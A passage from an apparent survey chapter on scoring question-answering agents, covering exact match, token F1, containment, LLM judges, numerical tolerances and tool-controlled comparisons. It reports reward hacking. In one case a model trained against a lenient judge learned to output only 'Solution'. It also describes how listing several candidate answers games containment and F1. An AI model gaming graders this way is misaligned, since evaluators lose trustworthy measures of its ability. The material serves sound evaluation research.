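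Extra words in a response lower its precision. The answer to the earlier question about Mother Love Bone is "Malfunkshun". If an agent replied "Andrew Wood's earlier band was Malfunkshun", only one of its six words would match, giving an F1 of 0.29. An average F1 of 0.5 can therefore come from an agent that is right half the time or from one that is nearly always right but wordy.

### Husky's results under both metrics

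Kim and colleagues report exact match and token F1 for several datasets. On HotpotQA, Husky leads FireAct by 5.0 points in exact match and 8.8 in F1 (46.6 to 37.8). The exact-match gap may be smaller because FireAct had trained on HotpotQA and learned how its answers are worded, so that a larger share of its good answers matched exactly, but the evidence for this is weak. FireAct's exact-match score is 73% of its F1 score, compared with 70% for Husky and 74% for Lumos, neither of which had trained on HotpotQA.

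Close rankings can change with the metric. On the rewritten IIRC questions, the version of Husky with a 13-billion-parameter planner beats GPT-4o by 32.5 to 31.0 in exact match but trails it by 37.2 to 37.3 in F1. The exact-match lead is only three questions out of 200, and differences in wording could easily account for it because GPT-4o had no training on IIRC's answers. On the rewritten DROP questions, however, Husky does relatively better in F1. The same version trails GPT-4o by half a point in exact match and ties it in F1. Together, the two datasets don't show that Husky's results come from matching the wording of the reference answers.

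### Looking for the gold answer anywhere in the response

Containment matching is looser and counts a response as correct if the normalised gold answer appears anywhere in it. It doesn't penalise full sentences and needs little or no answer extraction. If the gold answer is "Malfunkshun", "Andrew Wood's earlier band was Malfunkshun" passes, but so does "It was not Malfunkshun". The test is nearly useless for yes-or-no questions, since a simple search for "no" also matches "know" and "Norway".

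Containment also rewards agents for listing several candidates. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this hedging and gives the example of an agent that answers "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup. Brazil beat Italy in the final, so the response would pass a containment test, but the paper counts it as a failure because the agent did not commit to one team.

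Suppose an agent assigns three candidate answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct. Naming only the most likely one gives an expected score of 0.4, while naming all three gives 0.9 under containment, even though a user would still not know which to believe.

Token F1 can reward hedging too. Take two one-word candidates with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, where $p_1$ is the larger. Listing both with only a comma between them scores 2/3 if either is correct, so the list has the higher expected score when

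$$\tfrac{2}{3}(p_1 + p_2) > p_1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}p_1.$$

In the example above, listing the top two answers would raise the expected score from 0.40 to 0.47. Joining them with "and" adds a word that doesn't match, which lowers the score for a list containing the correct answer to 0.5, so hedging no longer raises the expected score. Only exact match gives no credit for either list.

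| Response | Gold answer | Correct | EM | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Barack Obama | Barack Obama | Yes | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Andrew Wood's earlier band was Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun | Yes | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| George H. W. Bush | George W. Bush | No | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Brazil and Italy | Brazil | No | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

For questions that ask for a list, Gupta and colleagues calculate precision and recall over whole answers instead of words. An agent that gives all four correct countries and four wrong ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Unlike token F1, this method gives no credit for a wrong name that shares words with the right one.

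### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a response agrees with the gold answer. It can accept "President Barack Obama" and reject "George H. W. Bush", which none of the word-matching rules can do reliably. In the simplest form, the judge receives a question $q$, a gold answer $g$ and a response $a$, and returns a verdict:

$$J(q, g, a) \in \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}.$$

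The judge does not have to know the answer itself, so a fairly small model may be enough. Luo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for several of their test sets. They gave it only the extracted answer because they thought the tested model's reasoning might bias the verdict. A judge could accept a wrong answer if it came with a confident but mistaken argument.

Other judges give partial credit. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested a method that prompts the judge twice, with the response and the gold answer in a different order each time, because a model's verdict can depend on which comes first. Each prompt produces a score $S_i$ of 0, 2 or 4, and the final score is

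$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4} + \frac{S_2}{4}\right).$$

A score of 60 from a judge that gives partial credit could mean that 60% of the answers were fully correct, or that fewer were and others were partly correct, so it is not directly comparable with a score from a yes-or-no judge.

### Judging only the answers that failed exact match

To save money, evaluators can first apply exact match and send only the failures to a judge. If a share $e$ of responses pass exact match and the judge accepts a share $j$ of the rest, the score is

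$$S = e + (1 - e)j.$$

Since $j$ cannot be negative, $S$ is never lower than $e$. The judge marks only the responses that exact match rejected, so it can restore credit that was wrongly denied but cannot take any away. If the judge gives consistent yes-or-no verdicts, $S$ also cannot be lower than the judge's own score on all the responses, because a response needs to pass only one of the two tests.

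This is mostly harmless, because exact match accepts few wrong answers. The judge's false acceptances matter more, and they raise weak agents' scores most. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. An agent with 35% wrong answers gains 1.75 points, and one with 60% wrong answers gains 3, which narrows the gap between them. A judge that marks every response has the same bias, so this is not a reason to avoid the two-stage design in particular. But it does mean that part of the rise from exact match to the combined score comes from wrong answers the judge accepted.

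### Agreement with human markers

Han and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied leaked benchmark pages) compared 54 language models with humans as markers of answers. They used 1,994 responses to questions from six datasets, including 342 from HotpotQA. Three trained annotators gave each response a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the models marked the same responses against the same gold answers.

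A good judge model agrees with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. Pairs of human annotators had an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.801. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.813 with the humans, and 27 of the 54 models qualified for the study's top tier.

Correlation would have been a weaker test. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that ranks the responses almost exactly as people do but scores them 0.3 points too low. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Such a judge might still be useful for ranking agents, even though its scores would be far too low.

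A model's size was a poor guide to its quality as a judge. Llama 3 70B had a kappa of 0.811, compared with 0.790 for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 8B, which Luo and colleagues used as their judge, had a correlation of 0.800 with the human scores, the lowest of the 36 models that passed the study's first test. Luo and colleagues also had two other judges mark the same answers, which is a sensible precaution with a judge of this quality.

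These results may overstate how well some of the judges did. Mixtral 8x22B was one of the four models that wrote the responses, so it judged some of its own. The results also pool HotpotQA with technical support questions and company documents, and a judge may do better on some of these than on others. Finally, the responses were all attempts to answer the question, so the study doesn't test how judges handle a response with no answer in it.

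### Empty and generic responses

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether LLM judges accept responses that contain no answer. They submitted ten such responses to questions from five datasets. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The others were phrases that might begin an answer, such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", including translations into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The judges had the gold answer, so they should have rejected every response.

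The table shows how often they accepted these responses on one of the datasets, a mixture of factual and commonsense questions.

| Judge | Average over ten responses (%) | Most successful response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.1 |

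Across the five datasets, GPT-4o as a judge accepted a single colon as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. Larger judges were often worse than smaller ones, as with the two Qwen models. Having the judge reason step by step or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, and sometimes made the problem worse.

Llama 3 70B was among the best judges in Han and colleagues' study, yet it accepted about two thirds of the worthless responses here. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, high agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a judge will reject a worthless one.

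Removing the question from the judge's prompt, which left only two short texts to compare, reduced the problem substantially. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why, but a judge that sees the question may start solving it instead of checking whether the response contains an answer. However, some comparisons depend on the question. "Washington" and "Washington, D.C." are the same answer to a question about the US capital, but "Washington" can also mean the state.

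Zhao and colleagues also trained more robust judges. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually contains nothing of substance, and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 existing training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set accepted almost none of the ten responses. Its kappa with human markers on 500 ordinary responses was 0.90, so the training had not simply made it reject more answers.

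The blank response is the most realistic of the ten for an agent benchmark, because an agent that runs out of steps may return nothing. A poor judge could mark that as correct. A program can prevent this by marking every empty extraction wrong before it calls the judge. Generic phrases are harder to filter out, but good answer extraction removes most of them.

### The same answers under four metrics

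Hasson and colleagues marked the same outputs with exact match, token F1 and two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. All the systems used GPT-4.1 to write their answers, so they differed mainly in how they searched. A-RAG is an agent with keyword and semantic search. ScalableRAG, the team's own agent, builds named sets of documents as it works, with or without a light index. HippoRAG2 and GraphRAG search a graph of facts built in advance, and a basic system retrieves 100 passages in a single search.

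The table shows the scores on 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA.

| System | GPT-4.1 judge | Gemini judge | EM | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-RAG | 87.1 | 85.6 | 61.1 | 74.6 |
| ScalableRAG, light index | 86.8 | 85.7 | 59.7 | 73.7 |
| ScalableRAG, no index | 85.7 | 84.6 | 59.6 | 72.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 58.5 | 65.7 |
| Basic retrieval | 43.8 | 42.9 | 25.9 | 35.0 |
| GraphRAG | 35.6 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 34.7 |

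The ranking of the systems hardly changes with the marking method, although ScalableRAG scores 0.1 points above A-RAG with the Gemini judge and the bottom two systems swap places under exact match. The gaps between systems change much more. HippoRAG2 is 2.6 points behind A-RAG in exact match, 9 in token F1 and 13 with the GPT-4.1 judge. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores could reasonably call the two systems about equal.

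A-RAG scored 26 points higher under the judge than under exact match, while HippoRAG2 scored only 15.5 points higher. If the judge was right to accept the extra answers, A-RAG's correct answers were more often worded differently from the gold ones. People did not mark these answers, so we can't tell from the table exactly how lenient the judges were. Judge models from two companies agreed to within 1.5 points on the first five systems, which is somewhat reassuring.

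The Gemini judge gave GraphRAG a score of 19.0, although 30.0% of its answers matched the gold answer exactly. Either Gemini rejected many answers that matched the gold ones after normalisation, or the judge and the exact-match program did not receive the same text. A two-stage design would have hidden this problem, because the combined score could not have fallen below 30.0. Marking every answer with both methods is a useful check.

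The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of agents of similar quality. In another test, Hasson and colleagues placed the evidence for 100 of the questions in a collection of a million documents. The GPT-4.1 judge gave 84.5 to ScalableRAG with an index, 82.5 to the version without one and 80.0 to A-RAG. Their exact-match scores were in the opposite order, at 49, 50 and 54. Neither ranking is reliable, because the exact-match gap between first and last is only five questions and the 95% confidence intervals for their judge scores overlap widely.

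Scores from papers that use different metrics should not be compared either. On Bamboogle, Kim and colleagues report 54.4% for Husky by exact match, while Liu and colleagues report 78.6% for their largest agent, with a language model marking the answers. The newer agent is probably better, but some of the 24-point difference comes from the marking. In the table above, judges scored the better systems 15 to 27 points higher than exact match did.

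### Using a metric as both reward and test score

In reinforcement learning, the marking rule can also serve as the reward. Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, trained models to answer questions about long documents with the reward

$$R(a, g) = F_1(a, g) + \mathrm{EM}(a, g).$$

With this reward, if the gold answer is "Barack Obama", an exact match earns 2 points and "President Barack Obama" earns 0.8, so the model can more than double its reward by dropping the title. If the gold answer is "George W. Bush", "George H. W. Bush" earns 0.86, so a wrong answer with similar wording can earn more than a correct answer in a different style. Over many such comparisons, training favours short answers with no titles, explanations or expressions of doubt.

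This is reasonable if users want short answers, but it is a problem when the researchers report the result as better reasoning. Li and colleagues also used exact match on SciTrek, a set of questions about collections of scientific articles, where their method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 30.8% to 46.5%. Better wording may account for part of that gain, but probably not most of it. Reinforcement learning with the same reward directly on the long documents should have taught the model much the same answer style, yet it reached only 32.9%.

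Luo and colleagues used exact match both as a reward when training on HotpotQA and to mark HotpotQA test answers. One baseline was Qwen2.5-7B trained only to give correct answers in the right format. On the half of the HotpotQA questions where the model was most confident, its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 41.8%. On six other datasets, which they marked with a judge or a mathematics checker, it fell from 54.9% to 53.1%. They suspect that the model overfitted its training data. Learning HotpotQA's answer style would produce this pattern, but so could changes in which questions the model was confident about.

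Results for search agents are similarly mixed. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a recipe from Search-R1, an earlier search agent rewarded for exact matches. Standard reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 58.1% to 71.0% on HotpotQA and from 48.3% to 60.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but lowered it from 20.4% to 13.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. BrowseComp-Plus questions need at least ten times as many tool calls, so the agent may have learned to stop searching too early. The drop is therefore not good evidence about answer style, but the gains on the two older benchmarks clearly did not carry over.

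A judge can be an even worse reward if the model learns to exploit its errors. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem with empty responses when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting phrases such as "Solution", and the model learned to write little else, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens. The same judge would have given this model a high test score even though it answered no questions.

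Researchers can detect such failures by using different metrics for training and testing. Liu and colleagues rewarded their agents for token F1 but reported scores from a language model judge. If an agent had learned only to shorten its answers, its score from the judge would barely improve, because the judge should accept the longer versions too. Using different metrics helps less if they share a weakness, so it also helps to have people mark a sample of answers from before and after training.

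## Marking numerical answers

A program that compares characters can't recognise the same number written in different forms. The answer to the earlier FinQA question about an airline's reorganisation items is 65.27%, but an agent could also correctly give it as 65.3%, 0.6527 or 1,733/2,655. Revenue of $1.7 billion may appear as 1,700 in a table headed "in millions", and accountants write a loss of 12.4 as (12.4).

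Exact match adds to the problem because its normalisation deletes punctuation. This rarely matters in a name, but it can change a number by removing the decimal point. The table shows the effect of the usual normalisation on several pairs of answers, with minus signs written as hyphens.

| Response | Gold answer | Same value | After normalisation | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,972 | 1972 | Yes | 1972 and 1972 | 1 |
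| 33.0 | 33 | Yes | 330 and 33 | 0 |
| 65.27% | 0.6527 | Yes | 6527 and 06527 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Yes | 12 and 05 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 1,700 million | Yes | 17 billion and 1700 million | 0 |
| -12.4 | 12.4 | No | 124 and 124 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 35 | No | 35 and 35 | 1 |

Exact match can accept a number with the wrong sign or a misplaced decimal point, whereas it rarely accepts a wrong name.

The pair 33.0 and 33 comes from GPT-4's trajectory for the question about Marcedes Lewis's touchdowns, where the code tool returned "33.0" for 42 − 9 and GPT-4 shortened this to 33 in its final answer. In the trajectory for the MATH problem about a point on a line, GPT-4 left the answer as −1.0. Under this rule, an agent that copies such outputs unchanged would lose credit for correct whole numbers.

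### How DROP's scorer handles numbers

DROP's official scorer splits an answer at spaces and hyphens and checks whether each piece is a number. It converts numbers to a standard form, so "33" and "33.0" both become 33.0. It deletes punctuation only from the other pieces, so numbers keep their decimal points.

This solves only part of the problem. The percent sign in "65.27%" stops the program from recognising it as a number, so the program deletes all the punctuation, including the decimal point, and gets 6527.0. Splitting at hyphens also removes minus signs.

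The scorer caused problems on Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models. The company expected models that did well on its other tests to do well on DROP too, but most had a token F1 below 10 out of 100. One fault described in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* was that the normalisation ignored some correct numbers if a line break followed them instead of a space.

In one example, a model wrote "10", left a blank line and then wrote "Passage:", as if starting another question. The scorer didn't split the text at line breaks, so it treated "10", the blank line and "Passage:" as a single piece, which is not a number and can't match a gold answer of 10. A model's score therefore depended partly on what it wrote after its answer. Cutting each response at the first line break before marking would have avoided this fault.

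### Absolute and relative tolerance

Another approach is to convert both answers to numbers and allow a small difference between them. Let $A^*$ be the response and $A$ the gold answer. An absolute tolerance $\delta$ accepts the response if

$$|A^* - A| \le \delta,$$

and a relative tolerance $\varepsilon$ accepts it if

$$|A^* - A| \le \varepsilon |A|.$$

An absolute tolerance is the same whatever the size of the answer. With $\delta = 0.5$, a growth rate of 0.6% passes when the correct rate is 0.2%, while 1,000,001 fails when the correct answer is 1,000,000. A relative tolerance scales with the answer but works poorly for dates and counts. At 1%, it accepts any year from 1990 to 2030 when the correct answer is 2010. If the correct answer is 0, a relative tolerance of any size accepts only 0.

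For the question about Texas and Washington, a 1% tolerance would accept every whole number from 1,953 to 1,991. The choice between 1,972 and 1,973, which depends on the source for Washington's area, would no longer matter. However, an agent that rounded badly would also get full credit, even though the question asks for the nearest whole number.

GPT-4's trajectory for the airline question ends in "65.2731%" because Husky's code tool rounds decimals to four places. Kim and colleagues don't print the gold answer, so the table compares the response with several forms the gold answer could take.

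| Possible gold answer | Exact match | Equal after rounding to the gold answer's decimals | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.2731% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 65.27% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 65.3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 65% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6527 | No | No | No |

Both numerical rules fail on the last form unless the program also converts between percentages and fractions.

Kim and colleagues mark FinQA by exact match, which is probably a large part of why the scores are so low. When GPT-4 generated Husky's training data, it reached the gold answer on 74% of FinQA questions, but the same version scored only 33.0% by exact match on the test questions. GPT-4 had no code tool in the test, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop, since many FinQA questions need only a subtraction or a division. On TabMWP, the other dataset of calculations from tables, GPT-4 scored 85% when generating training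 data and 96.2% in the test. The filter for FinQA training data was probably more lenient about rounding and percentages than the test was.

Husky's score of 20.8% on FinQA is therefore a poor estimate of how often it calculates the right value. The comparison with other agents is less affected, because they all used Husky's code tool. An agent could still gain or lose points just by rounding its final answer to two decimals.

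### Number Match

Strich and colleagues designed a more forgiving rule, Number Match, for their benchmark of financial questions. It ignores signs and powers of ten. Let $a^* = |A^*|$ and $a = |A|$ be the absolute values of the response and the gold answer. The response is correct if both $a^* < \varepsilon$ and $a < \varepsilon$, or if

$$|q - 1| < \varepsilon, \quad \text{where} \quad q = \frac{a^*}{a} \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{round}\left(\log_{10}(a^*/a)\right)}.$$

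Here "round" means rounding to the nearest whole number, and the threshold is $\varepsilon = 0.01$, or 1%. The logarithm measures how many powers of ten separate the two values. Removing that many powers of ten leaves $q$ close to 1 when the digits match.

| Response | Gold answer | $a^*/a$ | Powers of ten removed | $q$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.27 | 0.6527 | 100 | 2 | 1 | Accepted, as intended |
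| 101.5 | 100 | 1.015 | 0 | 1.015 | Rejected, 1.5% off |
| −12.4 | 12.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Accepted despite the wrong sign |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Accepted despite a tenfold error |

Number Match ignores powers of ten, which makes sense for financial reports. The gold answer to the question about Microchip Technology's shares is $229.3 million, which a model might write as 229.3, 229,300 (in thousands) or 229,300,000, and Number Match accepts all three. But it also accepts 1,000 when the gold answer is 100. That answer is almost certainly a mistake, because common financial units don't differ by a factor of ten.

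Signs are also ignored for a reason: both 12.4 and −12.4 are reasonable answers when a question asks how much revenue declined. But the sign is essential when a question asks for a growth rate. Entergy Louisiana's net revenue fell by about 15% from 2010 to 2011, and if signs are ignored, a model that reported 15% growth would get full credit.

The clause for small values prevents a division by zero when both answers are zero, but it can accept unrelated answers. If the gold answers are fractions, a rise of 0.9% is 0.009 and a fall of 0.2% is −0.002. Both are below 0.01 in absolute value, so Number Match treats them as equal.

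Apart from such small values, an unrelated number rarely passes by luck. If the ratio of a wrong answer to the gold answer is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of acceptance is

$$\log_{10} 1.01 - \log_{10} 0.99 \approx 0.0087,$$

or about 1 in 115. The larger risk is from systematic mistakes, such as subtracting two years' figures in the wrong order or reading thousands as millions. These are easy mistakes to make with financial tables, and an agent that avoids them gets no credit for its care.

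A stricter rule accepts fewer real errors but rejects more correct answers that follow a different convention. A compromise would be to require the sign to match and allow answers to differ only by factors that correspond to common units, such as 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000. This would accept 65.27 for 0.6527 but reject the growth of 15% and the tenfold error. It would also reject −12.4 for a decline of 12.4, so evaluators would have to tell agents which sign to use.

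Number Match is less of a concern when Strich and colleagues compare search methods using the same model to write the answers, because that model probably makes similar sign and unit errors whichever method finds the documents. It is more of a concern when comparing agents that calculate in different ways.

### A correct result and a correct program

FinQA provides a gold answer and a gold program for each question. The program lists the operations and the numbers from the report that produce the answer. For the airline question, it would presumably be a single division of 1,733 by 2,655.

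A response can be marked on its program's result or on the program itself. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, define execution accuracy as the share of questions for which the program's result is correct to within 1%. Program accuracy is the share for which the program matches the gold program.

A program with sound reasoning can fail on program accuracy. The airline's table also lists the five items that make up the total: 1,733, 325, 218, 199 and 180. A program that adds them and divides 1,733 by the sum gets the same percentage, but it doesn't match a gold program that takes the total directly from the table.

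Execution accuracy can accept faulty reasoning. Suppose revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,008, a growth rate of 0.8%. A program that divides the increase by the new revenue instead of the old gets 0.794%, which is within 1% of the correct value. In general, if the true growth rate is $g$, this mistake gives $g/(1+g)$, and the relative error is

$$\frac{g - g/(1+g)}{g} = \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

With a 1% tolerance, a program that calculates growth with the wrong denominator is still marked correct when growth is positive and below about 1%. At 15% growth, the relative error is about 13%, so the program is marked wrong.

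Husky writes ordinary Python, so evaluators would have to translate its code into FinQA's notation to measure program accuracy. Even then, matching programs would be a strict test, because there are many ways to write the same calculation.

Shu and colleagues report an execution accuracy of 76.81% on FinQA for their agent, compared with Husky's exact-match score of 20.8%. The newer agent is almost certainly better, since it uses DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model than any in Husky, and had to find its evidence among 52,847 passages, while Husky received the right page. But some of the 56-point gap, possibly tens of points, comes from accepting answers within 1% instead of requiring an exact match.

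### Three metrics and two winners

Different metrics can favour different systems on the same responses. In April 2026, *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (by Liu, Yang and colleagues, not the Liu and colleagues who trained search agents) tested four systems on 492 validation questions from FinQA. All four used Llama 3.1 8B but differed in how they supplied the financial report to the model. The baseline gave it the report excerpt directly. The structured-memory system stored table entries as labelled facts, such as "operating margin | 2020 = 12.5%", and supplied the twelve most relevant. Of the other two, one retrieved facts from both text and tables, and the other added free-form notes from a memory store.

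For the exact and close scores, a program took the last number in the response. It read numbers in parentheses as negative and converted fractions to percentages when the question or gold answer required a percentage. The close score also allowed a small tolerance. For the third score, Llama 3.1 8B itself judged whether the response agreed with the gold answer.

| System | Exact (%) | Close (%) | Judge (%) |
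|---|---|---|---|
| Structured memory | 35.4 | 42.3 | 56.5 |
| Baseline | 31.9 | 37.8 | 58.3 |
| Retrieval | 25.6 | 31.1 | 53.7 |
| Free-form memory | 23.6 | 29.3 | 51.4 |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures for some of these, such as 38.6% for the baseline's close score.)

Structured memory scores higher on the two numerical metrics, but the baseline, which gives the model the report with no memory system, gets a higher score from the judge. Liu and colleagues treat the numerical scores as primary and recommend structured memory for single questions like these. Had they treated the judge's score as primary, the same responses would have favoured the baseline. The leads are small, at about 17 questions in the exact score and 9 in the judge's. A team that picks its main metric after seeing such results can pick which method wins, so it is better to settle the metric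 beforehand.

Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the baseline's answers were correct but badly formatted. About 48% of its responses broke the required format and 58% contained more than one number, so taking the last number as the answer could easily give the wrong one. This explanation is plausible, but the judge was a small model marking its own answers and may have accepted some wrong ones.

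The metrics disagreed more sharply on ConvFinQA, where each question is one turn in a conversation about a report. The free-form memory system had the lowest close score of the four systems, 43.2%, but the highest judge score, 63.8%. Of its 1,490 answers, the judge accepted 314 that the numerical rule rejected. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge was wrong this time and that the system wrote fluent answers based on the wrong figures.

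They therefore blame the numerical rule for the gap on FinQA but the judge for a similar gap on ConvFinQA. Both explanations could be right, since memory-heavy systems broke the format less often on ConvFinQA. But no human marked the disputed answers. Having people check even a hundred from each dataset would show which metric was wrong more often.

### Equivalent expressions in mathematics

A numerical tolerance is no help when the answer is an expression such as $x^2 + x$, which an agent might write as $x(x+1)$. Symbolic equivalence checking handles these cases. A program converts both answers into a form that a computer algebra system can manipulate, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero:

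$$x(x+1) - (x^2 + x) = 0.$$

The same method shows that $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ are equal. If the system can't simplify the difference, the program can substitute several values for $x$. A clear difference at one value proves that the expressions differ, while agreement at every value tested means they are probably equal.

A marking program first has to isolate the answer and interpret its notation correctly. Hugging Face's leaderboard also included MATH-Hard, the 1,324 most difficult problems from MATH's test split. Each prompt contained five worked examples to show models how to present their answers. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* explains that the evaluation was broken and that the company turned to Math-Verify, which extracts mathematical answers and checks them symbolically.

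Math-Verify correctly treats $\{1,3\} \cup \{2,4\}$ and $\{1,2,3,4\}$ as the same set, although the strings differ. By default, it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3 but rejects 0.333, because it compares decimals to six places.

Whether 0.333 is an acceptable answer when the reference is 1/3 depends on the question. Competition problems usually require an exact value, so rejecting 0.333 is reasonable. If a question asks for the approximate share of a company's costs, 0.333 is a good answer. A 1% tolerance would accept it, but would also accept 22/7 for π, which is wrong in a problem that asks for an exact value. Evaluators therefore need different rules for the competition problems in MATH and the financial questions in FinQA.

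### Comparing rules with a judge

Some teams use an LLM judge for mathematics instead. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collected problems from South Korea's college entrance examination and tested models on 339 of them. It used GPT-5 to check whether each final answer was equivalent to the gold answer, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

To test the judge, they also used fixed rules to mark the 95,072 responses to the 227 problems with whole-number answers. The rules found a final answer in 70,431 responses (74.1%), and the resulting marks matched the judge's on 99.31% of these.

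| How the rules found the answer | Responses | Agreement with the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The response contained only the answer | 10,483 | 99.98 |
| The model put its answer in a box | 34,499 | 99.95 |
| A phrase introduced the answer | 13,343 | 98.89 |
| The number was on the final line | 12,106 | 97.40 |

The judge accepted 351 responses that the rules rejected, and it rejected 132 that the rules accepted. Park and colleagues attributed most of these disagreements to errors in the rules rather than leniency in the judge. Typically, the rules picked an intermediate number from a long solution, while the judge identified the stated answer. The table supports this, because 463 of the 483 disagreements involved the two less reliable ways of finding an answer.

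This is much better evidence for using a judge than the FinQA comparison, but GPT-5 is a far stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, and whole numbers are easy to compare. The result doesn't cover the 24,641 responses in which the rules found no answer. Many of these may have been unclear or incomplete, which would make them harder for a judge to mark too.

The check also leaves out the other 112 problems, whose answers include fractions, decimals and expressions. Park and colleagues point out that these are the cases they needed a judge for. If every problem had the same number of responses, the 99.31% figure applies to about half of the responses the judge marked (0.67 × 0.741 ≈ 0.50), probably the easier half.

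## Comparing agents that have different tools

Suppose two agents answer the same questions and a program scores them by the same rule, but one has a better search engine. For someone choosing an agent to use, the better search engine is a real advantage, because they want the complete system that answers best. A researcher with a new planner wants to know whether it uses the same tools better than other planners do. If the agents have different search engines, a higher score may come from the search engine rather than the planner.

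### Complete systems and planners

Let $S(p, T)$ be the score of planner $p$ with tools $T$. A system comparison gives each agent its own tools, and a planner comparison gives both agents the same ones. The difference between two systems has two parts:

$$S(p_1, T_1) - S(p_2, T_2) = [S(p_1, T_2) - S(p_2, T_2)] + [S(p_1, T_1) - S(p_1, T_2)].$$

The first bracket is the difference between the planners when both use the second agent's tools. The second bracket is what the first agent gains or loses by using its own tools instead. Developers can't separate the two if they run each agent only in its original form, because they also need to test the first planner with the second agent's tools.

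Yin and colleagues ran such a test. They compared Lumos, which uses another language model as its question answering tool, with ReWOO, a prompted agent in which GPT-3.5 both planned and answered sub-questions. A language model marked the agents' answers to HotpotQA questions. ReWOO got 42.4% right, while Lumos got 37.3% when Llama 2 answered its sub-questions and 45.9% when GPT-3.5 did. Lumos therefore scored 5.1 points below ReWOO as a complete system built on Llama 2, but 3.5 points above it when both used the same question answering tool. The change of tool accounts for the 8.6-point difference between Lumos's two scores.

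Giving both agents GPT-3.5 was a sensible control, but the evidence that Lumos has the better planner is weak. ReWOO scored higher than Lumos on both HotpotQA (30.4% vs. 29.4% exact match) and StrategyQA (66.6% vs. 65.7%).

### Sending every agent's calls to the same tools

Kim and colleagues extended this control to all the tools. On eleven datasets, they compared Husky with the prompted agents ReAct, ReWOO and Chameleon and the trained agents FireAct and Lumos. They sent every tool call from these other agents to the corresponding Husky module. A call to a calculator, for example, went to Husky's code model, which wrote a Python program that the interpreter then ran.

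With this control, Husky can't outscore another agent merely because its code model is better than that agent's calculator. The control also reduced Husky's lead on GSM8K. Yin and colleagues had reported that Lumos scored 47.1% when planning one step at a time and 50.5% when planning everything at once. With Husky's modules, Lumos scored 54.9%. If Kim and colleagues had used the better published score, Husky's lead would have been 27.4 points instead of 23.0.

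The main objection to giving agents the same tools is that a planner trained with other tools receives unfamiliar outputs. Lumos, for example, was trained to fetch a page about a subject with one action and pick out a relevant paragraph with another. If both calls go to Husky's search module, which returns a single short result, there is little for the second action to filter. Husky's planner does not have this problem because it was trained on trajectories that used the same search engine and Python interpreter.

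Routing also doesn't guarantee that agents have equal access to tools. Husky can send a whole reasoning step to its mathematics model, but an agent that can only call a calculator may never benefit from that model. This difference is part of the planner's design, and it doesn't show that the other agent had the same help and used it badly.

It is unclear how much unfamiliar tool outputs harm an agent's performance. FireAct scored 26.2% on HotpotQA in the tests by Yin and colleagues and 27.7% with Husky's modules. The samples of questions differed, and better tools could hide some harm, but the scores show no sign of a large drop. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that plan one step at a time with agents that write a full plan at the start. Both types' scores fell by similar amounts when the tools were made less reliable. A ranking of planners can therefore stay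 the same when the tools change, although unreliable tools are a different problem from unfamiliar ones.

Researchers could check this directly by running every agent twice, once with its original tools and once with the shared ones. If Husky won both times, the objection would be much weaker. They could also retrain each planner on trajectories from the shared tools so that the tools were no longer unfamiliar, but they would then be comparing planner designs and training methods rather than the agents that other teams released.

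### How much of a score comes from the tools

Kim and colleagues also kept Husky's planner fixed and replaced the model behind one tool at a time, training each replacement on the same trajectories. The table shows Husky's score in percent with the worst and best of three models, and its lead over the next-best agent when all agents used the best models. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores where Kim and colleagues report them.

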